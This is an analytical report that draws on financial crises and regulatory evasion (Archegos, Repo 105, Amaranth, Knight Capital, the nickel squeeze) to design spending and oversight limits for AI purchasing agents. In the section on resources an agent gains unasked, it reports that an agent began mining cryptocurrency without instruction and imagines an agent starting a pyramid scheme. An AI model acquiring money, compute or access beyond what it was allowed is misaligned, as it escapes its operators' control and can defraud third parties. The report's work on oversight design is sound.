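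Pinter and colleagues estimate that forced sales caused about half of the fall in gilt prices. They compared gilts of similar maturity that the funds held in different amounts, which helps to separate the effect of the sales from that of the government's announcement. They put the price discount at about 7%, or around 10% in their longer paper, *Fire sales of safe assets* (2024). Funds that pooled money from several pension schemes sold about 11 percentage points more of their gilts than funds with a single investor, probably because more people had to agree before new money could arrive.

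This suggests that a company running AI agents could take the cheap precaution of training a few reserve reviewers, giving them access to the system and testing them in advance. It might employ plenty of people who could review purchases, but without that access and training they are of little use in an incident.

### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

The Bank of England had five days to act, but traders in perpetual futures (crypto contracts with no expiry date) had only minutes on 10 October 2025. Software on these exchanges closes a trader's position without anyone's approval when the collateral runs low. SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds* puts the value destroyed across crypto markets at about $19.3 billion, with at least 1.6 million accounts liquidated. On one exchange, Hyperliquid, liquidations reached $2.1 billion in 12 minutes and left $304.5 million of losses that the traders'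 collateral did not cover, according to *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026).

This looks like a runaway spiral, but the best measurement suggests otherwise. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, used Hyperliquid's public trading records to estimate how much further selling each forced sale caused. The answer was only about 10 to 20 cents per dollar. If the ratio is λ, an initial forced sale of V leads to total sales of

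V ÷ (1 − λ).

At a ratio of 0.2, $100 million of forced sales would grow to $125 million. At 0.9, it would have grown to $1 billion.

The crash was still extremely fast, and 88% of the forced selling after its onset came within thirty minutes. Garcia Seuma attributes its severity mainly to the size of the initial shock and the withdrawal of buyers. The ratio stayed low partly because Hyperliquid's own backstop took over 63% of the forced sales, keeping them out of the open market. The estimate also covers only one exchange, so it would miss sales that set off liquidations elsewhere. The estimate does show that automatic limits can act within minutes without necessarily causing a cascade of further forced sales, if something absorbs the forced sales.

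When nobody will buy a bankrupt trader's position at a price the exchange can afford, the exchange forcibly closes solvent traders' positions on the other side. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026) found that Hyperliquid tended to close the affected accounts completely, with little regard to how much they had borrowed. *Crypto's biggest crash yet wasn't a failure, but proof the system works* (Bebnev, 2025) takes a favourable view of the liquidations, but it is too generous to the way exchanges chose whose positions to cut.

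The paper proposes instead that the exchange cut the most leveraged accounts first, and only as far as necessary. Suppose three traders each have $100 of their own money and hold positions of $1,000, $600 and $200. To remove $600, the exchange would reduce the first two positions to $500 each and leave the third alone, so that no position is more than five times the trader's own money. If it took the whole $600 from the first trader, the second trader's position would still be six times their own money. In the paper's model of the October event, partial cuts of this kind left the exchange with a lower expected shortfall.

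A smaller episode followed on 30 January 2026, when traders lost more than $2.56 billion of leveraged positions to liquidation, according to a report that Campbell and colleagues cite.

### What the remedies cost

Most remedies for procyclicality raise margin in calm markets so that it needs to rise less in stressed ones. Murphy and Vause (2021), in *A CBA of APC*, tested five of them on yen futures, using exchange rates going back to 1984. Without any remedy, margin averaged 2.6% of the contract's value.

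| Remedy | Effect on margin | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Floor based on ten years of prices | Prevents very low margin, but does little about sudden increases | Raises average margin by about 0.3% of the contract's value |
| Buffer of 25%, released under strain | Reduces swings modestly | Raises average margin by almost a quarter |
| Weight of 25% on a past crisis | Reduces both long swings and sudden increases | Raises average margin considerably, and can ask for too little in a worse crisis |
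| Cap on margin | Reduces both | Leaves other members to cover more of an extreme loss |
| Model that reacts more slowly | Reduces both | Raises average margin slightly |

The buffer even increased the largest margin calls when Murphy and Vause applied it to a mix of three currencies. For example, if margin rises from $1,000 to $1,400, the trader has to find $400. With a 25% buffer on top, the requirement rises from $1,250 to $1,750, so the trader has to find $500 unless the clearing house releases the buffer. In the test, the clearing house released it only when margin reached the top 1% of its historical range. A lower trigger would release the buffer more often but might leave nothing for a severe crisis.

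Traders can also prepare for a margin increase if they know it is coming. BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO found that most clearing houses let members calculate margin on their existing portfolios, but only some let them test hypothetical market conditions. The three bodies' final reports of January 2025, summarised in IOSCO (2025), propose ways to make margin more transparent and predictable. But better forecasts don't make the increase smaller, and a warning may come too late to help.

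For the purchasing company, a reserve would mean running fewer agents than the ratio allows on a normal day. If it ran 76 agents instead of 96, it could lose a fifth of its review capacity without having to stop any. To withstand losing half of that capacity, it could run only 48 agents all year. Mehta's plan to tighten requirements when AI capabilities surge is similar because laboratories would build up protection before an incident.

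Alternatively, a regulator could relax the rule during an incident. If it lowered the minimum ratio from 20% to 10%, the company could keep all 96 agents after its capacity halved. But oversight, unlike a bank's capital, can't pay for losses, so the company would check a smaller share of purchases when more of them may be bad. Relaxing the rule makes more sense if the agents are working properly and capacity fell for another reason, such as two reviewers being ill.

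### When an incident halves review capacity

Suppose the company is running 96 agents, the most that the 20% minimum allows. One morning several invoices turn out to be fake. The reviewers start to phone suppliers before they approve anything, so each review takes twelve minutes instead of six. Their capacity falls from 240 reviews a day to 120, and the limit becomes

120 × 80% × $500 ÷ 20% ÷ $5,000 = 48 agents.

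The company has to stop 48 agents at once, and some will be halfway through an order. An agent may have paid a deposit without confirming delivery, or placed an order without recording it. The same four reviewers will probably have to sort this out.

If each unfinished order takes twelve minutes, it uses up one review. Each lost review lowers the limit by 0.4 agents. With one unfinished order for each stopped agent, the first 48 stops therefore lead to about 19 more, which lead to about eight more, and so on. If u is the number of unfinished orders per stopped agent, the total number of agents that have to stop is

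48 ÷ (1 − 0.4 × u),

up to the full 96. This is the same formula as for the crypto liquidations, with 0.4 × u as the ratio.

| Unfinished orders per stopped agent | Further stops caused by each stop | Agents still running |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 36 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 16 |
| 1.25 or more | 0.5 or more | 0 |

So a ratio rule can produce something like a margin spiral, although this one ends when the reviewers have cleared the unfinished orders. It happens only if the company subtracts clean-up time from review capacity and recalculates the limit during the day. If the company ignored clean-up time, it could keep 48 agents running. But with one unfinished order per stopped agent, the reviewers would have time to check only 72 of the 480 purchases those 48 agents make each day, or 15% instead of the usual 25%.

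The company has better ways to break the loop. It could let healthy agents finish their current orders but not start new ones. It could also keep all 96 agents and cut each one's allowance from $5,000 to $2,500, which would reduce exposure to the same $240,000 a day with fewer abandoned orders. Campbell and colleagues similarly prefer partial cuts to complete closures. Or the company could call in four reserve reviewers. If they worked as fast and caught as many errors as the regular staff, capacity would return to 240 reviews and no agent would have to stop.

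### When stopping agents is the right response

Apart from the clean-up, the third step of the margin spiral is missing when a company stops an AI agent. A trader who sells wheat in a falling market pushes the price down for everyone who still holds it, but stopping a purchasing agent doesn't usually make other agents' purchases riskier. If the stopped agent was faulty, the danger falls.

A sudden cut is therefore right when the agents themselves may be the cause. Suppose that stopping an agent for a day costs $100 in delayed work, so 48 agents cost $4,800. Under the margin rule's assumptions, a faulty agent loses $400 before somebody stops it, or $19,200 for 48. Stopping them is worthwhile if the chance that they share a fault is above

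$4,800 ÷ $19,200 = 25%.

If the fault could cost each agent's whole $5,000 allowance, the threshold drops to 2%. The company could rarely rule out a 2% chance in the first hour of an incident, so it should stop the agents before investigating.

A rule that cuts every agent equally would handle several cases badly. Some agents do urgent work. Delaying an order for printer paper does almost no harm, but delaying a hospital's medicines could be worse than overpaying for them. Other agents check invoices for fraud, and switching them off would make the remaining purchases more dangerous. An attacker could also send a flood of obviously fake invoices to overload the reviewers and shut down the company's purchasing.

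The company could decide in advance which agents to stop first. Agents involved in the incident would lose their access immediately. The others could have an hour or two to finish their work, and the most urgent work could continue with a person approving each order. This delay carries a risk, since an agent that seems to be working properly might have the same fault as those in the incident.

### Drills and simulations

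A company could find out fairly cheaply whether it is vulnerable to the spiral by switching off half its agents without warning in a realistic copy of its purchasing system, then counting the unfinished orders and timing how long people take to resolve them. In the example, the spiral would be a minor problem if there were less than about half an unfinished order per agent. More than one per agent would be a reason to change the rule before applying it to real purchases.

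Regulators could compare rules by applying the same artificial shock to each. *The Impulsive Approach to Procyclicality* (Gurrola-Perez and Murphy, 2024) uses this method to measure how strongly margin models react to a change in market conditions. For agents, the shock could be a day when review time doubles. The test would record how many agents each rule stopped, how quickly it stopped them, and how long the limit took to recover. Regulators should then repeat the test with a fault planted in the agents, because a rule that barely reacts to a false alarm may also be slow to stop a real problem.

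The effect of many companies cutting back on the same day is harder to test. If they all rely on one model and it fails, they may compete for the same temporary staff or switch to the same rival model. The simulation framework in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) is a starting point. It links market stress to the agents' autonomy, how much they differ and how closely their actions are connected. Gong has not validated the full framework, and it describes financial trading, where one agent's sales directly affect another's losses.

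A simulation for purchasing agents would need clean-up times from company drills and would vary the share of companies that use the same model. If stopping agents at one company rarely caused trouble at another, each company could safely use a limit that reacts within minutes. If the trouble spread, regulators would have a reason to require reserve reviewers and to stagger the cuts for agents that showed no sign of the fault.

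## Does activity move to where the limit does not count it?

If the company with 200 purchasing agents may run only 96 of them, it could pay another firm to run the other 104, or switch them off only on the day the regulator counts. Banks and traders have often kept a risk but moved it to where the limit did not count it. Much of this was legal, and outsiders usually understood it only after a collapse.

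### Risk moved to another company

Before the financial crisis, large banks set up separate companies, called conduits, to hold loans and securities that paid off over three to five years. The conduits raised the money by selling commercial paper, short-term IOUs that they typically had to replace every 30 days or less. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, found that most of the sponsoring banks' guarantees obliged the banks to buy the paper back at full value if investors stopped renewing it. Holding assets this way is **off-balance-sheet activity**, business whose risk a firm still bears but which its reported accounts or ratios do not count.

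The bank had to hold at most a tenth as much capital against the guarantee as it would have held against the same assets on its own books. If $100 of loans normally required $8 of capital, moving them to a conduit cut the requirement to 80 cents or less. The guarantee was supposed to lapse if the assets defaulted, but the contracts usually measured default by a slow-moving indicator, such as the share of late payments, so the paper almost always matured before the guarantee lapsed.

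The amount of this paper doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. In August the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds that held mortgage securities, and many investors in conduits stopped renewing their paper. By December only $833 billion was left.

Most of the losses fell on the banks. Only 2.5% of the commercial paper had defaulted by the end of 2008, and every investor with the usual type of guarantee got their money back. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, assuming the conduits' assets lost 5 to 15% of their value.

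Saving capital seems to have been an important motive. Banks with less equity relative to their assets sold more of the paper whose guarantees brought capital relief, but not more of the paper whose guarantees brought none.

The obvious fix is consolidation, counting the conduit's assets as the bank's own. Countries such as Spain and Portugal never allowed the capital relief, and Acharya and colleagues note that banks there sponsored no conduits. These banks may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that banks lose interest in conduits that no longer save them capital.

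### Balance sheets that shrank for a few days

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008, hid assets for seven to ten days at a time. In an ordinary repo, a bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back soon, and its accounts show the debt. In deals it called Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash and used the larger margin to justify recording the deal as a sale. It repaid other debts with the cash, so both its assets and its debts looked smaller at the end of the quarter. A few days later it borrowed again and bought the securities back.

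*Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), the official report on Lehman's bankruptcy, gives the effect on net leverage, roughly the bank's assets divided by its owners' money.

| Quarter ending | Assets removed | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

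Lehman's auditor usually regarded a change of 0.1 in its leverage ratio as material. Lehman was trying to satisfy investors and rating agencies rather than meet a regulator's minimum, so publishing a ratio can be enough to make a firm manipulate it.

The deals cost more than ordinary repos, and Valukas concluded that their purpose was to reduce the reported figures. Lehman had an internal rule limiting how much its use of the deals could jump at the end of a quarter. A former financial controller said the rule ensured that the deals had a legitimate purpose, but Valukas saw no reason for the rule except to keep the deals from attracting attention. Lehman's directors, the rating agencies and government regulators told Valukas they had not known about the deals. His report came out 18 months after the bankruptcy.

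Other banks continued to shrink at quarter-ends. *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (2015) estimates that non-US banks took an average of $170 billion out of one large US repo market before each quarter-end, more than double that market's fall during the 2008 turmoil. The banks returned as soon as the new quarter began. According to *Seasonality in Repo Markets Described in Latest Working Paper* (2015), a summary from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, the evidence came from confidential regulatory data. The data were frequent enough for researchers to find the pattern without waiting for a bank to fail.

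The fix is to calculate the ratio from daily averages, as large US banks do for their supplementary leverage ratio. Liberty Street Economics reports that US banks did not show the quarter-end pattern in the same repo market. US banks did show one in another repo market, where European banks' net lending fell from about $33 billion on a normal day to less than $0.25 billion at quarter-end. Daily averages therefore seem to help, but the comparison is imperfect.

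Du, Tepper and Verdelhan, in *Deviations from Covered Interest Rate Parity*, provide a sharper test. A bank can borrow dollars directly, or borrow yen, exchange them for dollars and agree in advance on the rate for changing them back. The two should cost the same, and banks can profit from any gap. But the trade takes up space on the balance sheet. If a bank needs 3% capital against it and wants a 10% return on that capital, the gap has to be at least

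3% × 10% = 0.3% a year.

The gap widens exactly one month before the end of the quarter for one-month contracts, and exactly one week before for one-week contracts. New contracts signed from those dates on will appear in the quarter-end accounts. Three-month contracts, which appear in a quarter-end report whenever the bank signs them, show no such pattern.

The effect became stronger after January 2015, when European banks began calculating their leverage ratios from a single quarter-end figure instead of an average of month-end figures. They also had to start publishing the ratios that month, so Du and colleagues can't attribute the whole change to the new calculation.

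### Positions moved to another exchange

In 2006 the hedge fund Amaranth held very large positions in natural gas on two exchanges. The New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX) had to monitor its traders and could order them to cut their positions, while the Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) had no limits. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007) reconstructs what happened from millions of trades.

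On 8 August, NYMEX told Amaranth to reduce its position in contracts for September delivery. Amaranth had sold about 54,000 of these the day before. Its traders first moved part of the position into October contracts, and NYMEX objected to that too. By 11 August, Amaranth had cut its September position on NYMEX to about 22,000 contracts, which the exchange accepted. But it had increased its position on ICE. By the end of the month it had sold nearly 100,000 September contracts, mostly on ICE, so a one-cent change in price was worth $10 million.

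NYMEX had no routine access to ICE's data. On 24 July it could see that Amaranth had sold 54,074 September contracts, but not that it had sold another 16,879 on ICE. For October, NYMEX could see that Amaranth had bought 24,136 contracts, but not that it had sold 21,881 on ICE, which left its overall October position close to zero. An exchange that set limits from its own records alone could therefore miss a dangerous trader or restrict one whose positions nearly cancelled out.

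Amaranth's gas positions lost more than $2 billion between late August and mid-September, and the fund had to liquidate its whole portfolio. Some observers thought the collapse proved that the market worked, because a reckless trader had failed without bringing down others. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations disagreed, since utilities and their customers had already paid inflated prices for winter gas.

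Voluntary disclosure did little to solve the problem. In February 2007, NYMEX began requiring traders who wanted an exemption from its limit to disclose large positions elsewhere. About four months later, it had received only two applications with such disclosures. The subcommittee wanted Congress to put both exchanges under the same rules and the CFTC to monitor traders' combined positions. Federal limits now apply across exchanges, but the exception for natural gas still gives a trader a separate allowance on each exchange. There is little evidence of how much harm the wider limits, or position limits in general, have prevented.

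### Contracts that the limit left out

Amaranth's contracts on ICE were legally swaps rather than futures. In a swap, one party pays the other as the price of gas changes, so a trader can make or lose the same amount as on a futures contract. A law passed in 2000 had exempted electronic energy exchanges such as ICE from the CFTC's oversight. When Amaranth's lead energy trader predicted that the CFTC would ask about a price jump, another trader replied, "Until they monitor swaps no big deal."

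The Senate's investigators could obtain records of swaps on ICE from the exchange, but no exchange had a record of swaps that two parties agreed on privately.

In 2010, Congress gave the CFTC power over swaps, including the power to limit positions in swaps that serve the same purpose as futures. The CFTC's 2021 rule limits those positions, but only for commodities. The investment firm Archegos could still use swaps on stocks to build huge positions that no single bank could see in full.

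The repair is sound in principle, because a limit should count two contracts equally if they expose a trader to the same loss, whatever they are called. But somebody has to decide which contracts are equivalent, and traders can design new ones faster than regulators can write definitions.

### How operators could avoid a limit

An operator could copy the banks' conduits by paying an outside firm to run agents for it. Suppose the purchasing company keeps 96 agents, has a contractor run the other 104, and promises to cover the contractor's losses. Its reported exposure falls to $480,000 a day, but it still bears the risk on the full $1 million. A regulator could count the contractor's $520,000 as the company's exposure because of that promise. If the contractor really bore the losses, the $520,000 should count towards the contractor's limit.

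Work passed to a company's own sub-agents is easier to deal with than work passed to outside agents, because the aggregation rule already counts everything under common control. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared platforms with agreed rules, and the open internet, which has no central authority. The company can switch off its own agents and write conditions into the contractor's contract. But if the contractor's agents then hire others on the open internet, the company may not know those agents exist.

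Besides requiring sub-agents to hold their own certificates, Baxi proposes a register that would record each agent's unique identity, a digital fingerprint of its model, information about its training, and its first test results. A regulator could use the fingerprints to add up all the agents that run on one model, which would help with faults they share. But an operator could leave some agents off the register unless banks and other services refuse to deal with unregistered ones.

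Accounts with several providers raise the same problem as Amaranth's trading on two exchanges. If three card issuers each allow the company $1 million a day, it can spend $3 million without breaking any issuer's limit. To limit the total, the issuers would have to report to a common body that added up the company's spending.

Reporting dates would be even easier to exploit with agents than with bank assets, because the company could switch off 104 agents in minutes and restart them the next morning. If it did this once every 90 days, its average exposure would be

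(89 × $1,000,000 + $480,000) ÷ 90 ≈ $994,000 a day.

Averaging the daily counts over a month would expose the trick, but an average can hide a short spike. Suppose the company ran 80 agents for 29 days and 500 on the thirtieth. The monthly average would be 94, just inside the limit of 96, although the company could lose $2.5 million on that one day. An agent can spend its whole allowance in minutes, so it would be better to enforce the limit continuously.

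Some business would move without any attempt at evasion. After the UK introduced its leverage rule, the affected dealers charged about 0.2 percentage points a year more than others to provide dollars through currency contracts, or $20,000 a year on $10 million. Cenedese, Della Corte and Wang (2021) found that some clients increased their trading with unaffected dealers they already knew. Customers of a company that must pay for more reviewers could switch to a cheaper competitor outside the rule, so the total risk might not fall even if every company obeyed the law.

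### Crypto wallets

Banks can count payments because ordinary money has to pass through them. They can also identify their customers, stop a payment or freeze an account. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that cryptocurrency removes this control point. If an agent controls its own crypto wallet, generally nobody can freeze the wallet or reverse its transactions.

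Marino and Juels describe an agent that was trying to tip somebody $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000 by mistake. A bank might have recovered a payment like that.

Exchanges that convert crypto into ordinary money, and companies that hold wallets for customers, can still check their customers. Issuers of some stablecoins (tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar) can freeze them. Marino and Juels accept that these controls reduce the danger but point out that users can choose services with weak checks. They suggest limits on how much crypto an agent can receive and spend, and wallets that also need a person's signature.

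Crypto is difficult to count because the public record shows the balance at a Bitcoin address but doesn't name the owner. A regulator that wanted to add up an operator's holdings would need to know both. A bank knows both for its own accounts, though it keeps the balances private.

If an operator funds a wallet from a bank account, the regulator could partly solve this problem by counting money as exposure when it leaves the bank for an exchange, since the wallet can't lose more than it contains. This would miss anything the agent later earned in crypto, so an agent that trades well or receives payments could end up holding more than its original allowance.

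### Resources an agent gains unasked

In all the financial cases, people moved the risk because they expected to benefit. Operators might do the same with AI agents, and regulators have familiar responses, such as wider definitions, audits and penalties. An agent could also gain money, computing power or access that its operator never meant it to have. Finance has no close equivalent, because a swap can't acquire more collateral on its own.

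This has already happened. Marino and Juels cite a report by researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, that their ROME agent began mining cryptocurrency without any instruction. One case can't show how common such behaviour is, but it shows that even an honest operator's list of what it gave an agent may be incomplete. The token that the agent at PocketOS found left the same kind of gap in the operator's list.

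A fine can discourage an operator from hiding agents from a regulator, but it has no direct effect on an agent that gains resources by itself. The operator will often want to help find such an agent, though. It may be paying for the agent's computing power, which gives it a reason to look for unexplained bills, whereas Lehman's managers had no such reason to expose Repo 105.

The two problems can overlap. In one of Marino and Juels' scenarios, an operator tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit, and the agent starts a pyramid scheme. The operator did not ask for fraud, but it would gain from the proceeds and might prefer not to know where they came from. A rule that excused every operator whose agent acted unasked would reward such ignorance. A better rule would count the resources against the operator's limit either way and reserve the heaviest penalties for operators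 that hid them or failed to look for them.

Operators and developers can also test for the problem in advance. Marino and Juels want developers to check whether agents can learn to use cryptocurrency by themselves, including agents that nobody intends to give a wallet. An operator could learn from such tests what an agent is able to do, but would still need to compare what the agent uses with what it was allowed.

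### Which resources someone can count

No resource that agents control passes through a single point where one organisation already counts all of it. Payments through banks come closest, because a regulator could total each operator's payments from the banks' records without relying on the operator's own figures. If it did this continuously, operators also couldn't avoid the limit by reducing their activity only on reporting dates.

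Rented computing power is nearly as easy to count, because cloud companies and model providers measure it for billing. But a company that buys its own machines and runs a downloadable model on them makes one large payment, and after that no provider sees how many agents it runs. A regulator could count the machines when the company buys them, but not the work they do.

Crypto can be counted mainly where it enters or leaves the ordinary financial system, though stablecoins can also be counted where an issuer can freeze them. Bitcoin that an agent earns and spends without using an exchange would not be counted either way. An operator that wanted a dependable limit would therefore have to keep its agents away from wallets they can control on their own.

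Each service can list the credentials it has issued and restrict what they give access to, as Railway could for PocketOS, but no one has a list of the credentials for every service. A regulator would therefore have no total to limit, and each service would have to set its own restrictions.

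## Do limits hold when they are reached?

A limit that counts everything an agent controls can still fail if somebody raises it, switches it off or never connects it to the agent. Suppose the purchasing company's 96 agents have spent their whole $480,000 by mid-afternoon, and a manager wants one more delivery. Whether spending stops depends on what the payment system does and who can overrule it.

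Financial firms have often been in this position, and official reports describe some of the worst outcomes in detail.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

The Swiss bank Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when Archegos, which invested the trader Bill Hwang's fortune, defaulted. The bank had set two limits on what it could lose if Archegos failed. One capped "potential exposure", an estimate of the loss at 95% confidence, at $20 million. The other capped the loss in a hypothetical market crash at $250 million.

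Archegos exceeded both limits for much of the year before it collapsed. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the law firm Paul, Weiss prepared for a committee of the bank's directors, describes how staff excused the breaches:

- In August 2020, potential exposure reached almost $530 million. Staff gave the figure little weight because they had doubted such estimates since the bank changed its method that January.
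- In September, the managers who earned revenue from Archegos persuaded the risk department to replace the "Severe Equity Crash" test with a milder one called "Bad Week". Archegos was still at nearly twice the limit.
- In early 2021, the risk department lowered Archegos's credit rating but raised its limits to $50 million and $500 million.

Credit Suisse held too little margin from Archegos to protect itself. Most of Archegos's positions were swaps, on which it had posted an average of 20%. In 2019, Archegos said that another bank required less margin, and Credit Suisse cut the rate to 7.5%. The margin was also a fixed dollar amount. If Archegos posted $7.50 on a $100 position and the shares doubled, that $7.50 had to cover a $200 position, a rate of 3.75%.

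The bank had the right to demand more margin from Archegos on three days' notice but was afraid to lose it as a client. When the risk department suggested an extra $1 billion in February 2021, the business side replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". Archegos eventually agreed to $500 million, mostly money it already held at the bank.

That same month, engineers calculated that applying the rules for Archegos's ordinary share portfolio to its swaps would require another $3 billion in margin. The manager who ran the business's own risk checks, and who had previously dealt with Archegos as a salesman, asked for a gentler formula. This reduced the figure to about $1.3 billion, but Archegos ignored the proposal. Between 11 and 19 March the bank returned $2.4 billion of excess margin to Archegos, which defaulted a week later.

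An extra $3 billion would have covered more than half of the loss. Archegos might have left instead, but that would also have spared the bank the loss.

The staff had some reason to distrust the exposure figure. Three weeks before the default, the model's estimate of potential exposure was close to zero, so by then even strictly enforcing the limit on it would have achieved nothing. But a bank that distrusts its risk estimates needs a cruder limit, such as a cap on the total size of a client's positions. Credit Suisse introduced such caps only after the loss.

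Credit Suisse also set minimum margins and moved its US swap clients to margin that adjusts as their positions change. Large breaches lasting more than five days now had to go to the bank's executive board. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse claws back pay as it faults staff for Archegos* reports that the bank ousted nine executives, punished 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million in pay.

The purchasing company could excuse a breach in much the same way. If it ran 200 agents when the rule allowed 96, a manager could present a slightly better score in the next test of the reviewers as progress and ask for another month.

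### The nickel market in March 2022

Credit Suisse's limits had no effect until somebody chose to act on them. The London Metal Exchange (LME) had automatic limits, called price bands, which rejected any order too far from a reference price, but its junior staff could switch them off.

The price of nickel more than tripled between 4 and 8 March 2022. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), the LME's overnight team in Hong Kong, usually two people, first widened the price bands to keep up with the market. Traders then asked the team directly to let their higher-priced orders through. At 4:49 a.m. London time on 8 March, the team switched the bands off. The price rose from $60,000 a tonne to $101,365 in the next 79 minutes.

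The team was doing what the LME had trained it to do. It understood the bands as protection against typing errors and faulty algorithms, so it thought that orders traders intended to place should go through. Staff could switch the bands off without permission, and senior managers found out only about a day later. An internal report had warned of the practice in October 2021. The LME had also documented its wider set of bands so poorly that an outside firm reviewing its controls did not know they existed.

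The exchange then faced a second limit, its own margin requirement. By the time senior managers met that morning, the price had fallen back to about $80,000, but margin calls at that price would have totalled about $20 billion, compared with the record of $5.1 billion set the day before. Several members would probably have defaulted, so the LME suspended nickel trading at 8:15 a.m. and cancelled every trade made since midnight.

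The cancellations protected the members who faced the margin calls at the expense of traders who had sold at high prices. Two trading firms, Elliott and Jane Street, challenged the decision. Macfarlanes' *FCA fines London Metal Exchange in first enforcement action against RIE* reports that the High Court found the cancellations lawful.

The FCA does not give a figure for the total loss, but the nickel market stayed shut for eight days and the LME paid a fine of £9.2 million. The exchange commissioned an independent review from the consultancy Oliver Wyman, then promised better daily price limits and closer monitoring. It also began to collect weekly reports on large positions held outside the exchange. Those positions had been the largest driver of the price swings.

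By 8 a.m. the LME may have had no better option than to cancel the morning's trades, since $20 billion of margin calls could have started a margin spiral. But it might have avoided that choice if somebody had stopped trading at 5 a.m. A company whose agents send irreversible payments would be in a worse position, because it couldn't cancel them.

The case also shows why people may doubt that a limit will hold when enforcing it would ruin the enforcer. If a factory can buy parts only through its agents, a hard limit of $480,000 could halt production, so somebody will probably lift the limit. The factory needs another way to place urgent orders before it can credibly refuse to raise the limit.

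### Knight Capital

The US broker Knight Capital had never connected its limit to the system that sent orders, so orders could exceed the limit without anyone waiving it.

On 1 August 2012, Knight began using new trading software, but a technician had forgotten to copy it to one of eight servers. That server still ran old code that no longer tracked whether a customer's order had been filled, so it kept buying and selling. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 small orders into more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

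Knight Capital's unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million position limit. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains why the limit had no effect. Knight's main risk screen showed positions after the trades had happened, and people had to react to what they saw. The screen didn't display the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

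Before the market opened, Knight's system also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but nobody acted on them. When staff tried to fix the problem, they made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required better controls than Knight had. Under the rule, a broker must have controls designed to stop orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. Knight's compliance staff had mostly listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not ask what would happen if the order system itself went wrong.

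The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review, among other things, the automatic link between its capital limits and its orders.

AI agents can fail in much the same way, by repeating a task because they don't register that they have finished it. A dashboard that shows the purchasing company's total spending would help about as little as Knight's screen did. If the agents normally took six hours to spend $480,000 but a fault made them 20 times faster, they would spend it all in 18 minutes. An employee who checked the dashboard every half hour could easily look only after they had reached the ceiling.

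### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares. The trader typed that amount into the field for the number of units, which created an order for $444 billion across 349 stocks.

The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large UK banks and investment firms, describes two kinds of control in the trading system. An individual trader could override a soft block but not a hard block. The order set off 711 alerts, 65 of them hard blocks, but the system listed them all in one window that showed only the first 18 lines. The trader overrode the soft blocks without having to scroll down. A second window then showed the total value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

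The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on the same incident makes it possible to work out what happened to the $444 billion:

| What happened | Amount |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped it when the trader entered the order | $248 billion |
| The execution system blocked it before trading began | $7 billion |
| The execution system suspended it during trading | $163 billion |
| The trader cancelled it after about 14 minutes | about $25 billion |
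| Citigroup sold it | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of a Citigroup trader's mistaken order, but the warnings that the trader could override stopped none of it. The trading algorithm also spread its sales over the day, which gave the trader time to notice the mistake. Even so, a broad index of European shares fell by about 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

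The teams responsible for monitoring the trading contributed very little. One did not react to 284 alerts. Another's software had filtered out nearly all the alerts about suspended orders, and that team emailed a warning about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

A hard block on the total value of an order would have prevented the whole incident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013, but the London desk did not. London did have a hard limit of $2 billion per stock, which Citigroup cut to $250 million afterwards. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls before the incident. Together, the two regulators fined the firm £61.6 million.

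The trader behaved like the paid testers who approved most of the dangerous commands an AI agent showed them. If the purchasing company showed an employee a warning for every unusual order, it should expect the employee to behave the same way. The company could instead refuse any order above $5,000 outright and keep warnings for the few cases where a person's judgement might change the decision.

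### When AI agents overrun their budgets

The best collection of cases in which AI agents exceeded a budget comes from Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*. Khan searched public bug reports for 21 software projects that people use to build or run agents, with search terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". Of 167 candidates, Khan kept 110:

- 63 confirmed overruns
- 28 cases in which the software's maintainers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken
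- 14 requests for such a control
- 5 borderline cases

The most common pattern across the 110 was a retry loop, in which an agent keeps repeating a step that fails.

The catalogue shows that overruns happen in many independent projects, but not how often. Khan looked for projects with signs of budget problems and searched them for more, and nobody counted the runs that stayed within budget. The catalogue also leaves out commercial products that keep their bug reports private. A check of 20 popular projects, chosen without budget-related search terms, found relevant reports in 12. This makes it less likely that the search method produced the pattern, but it doesn't show what share of runs go over budget.

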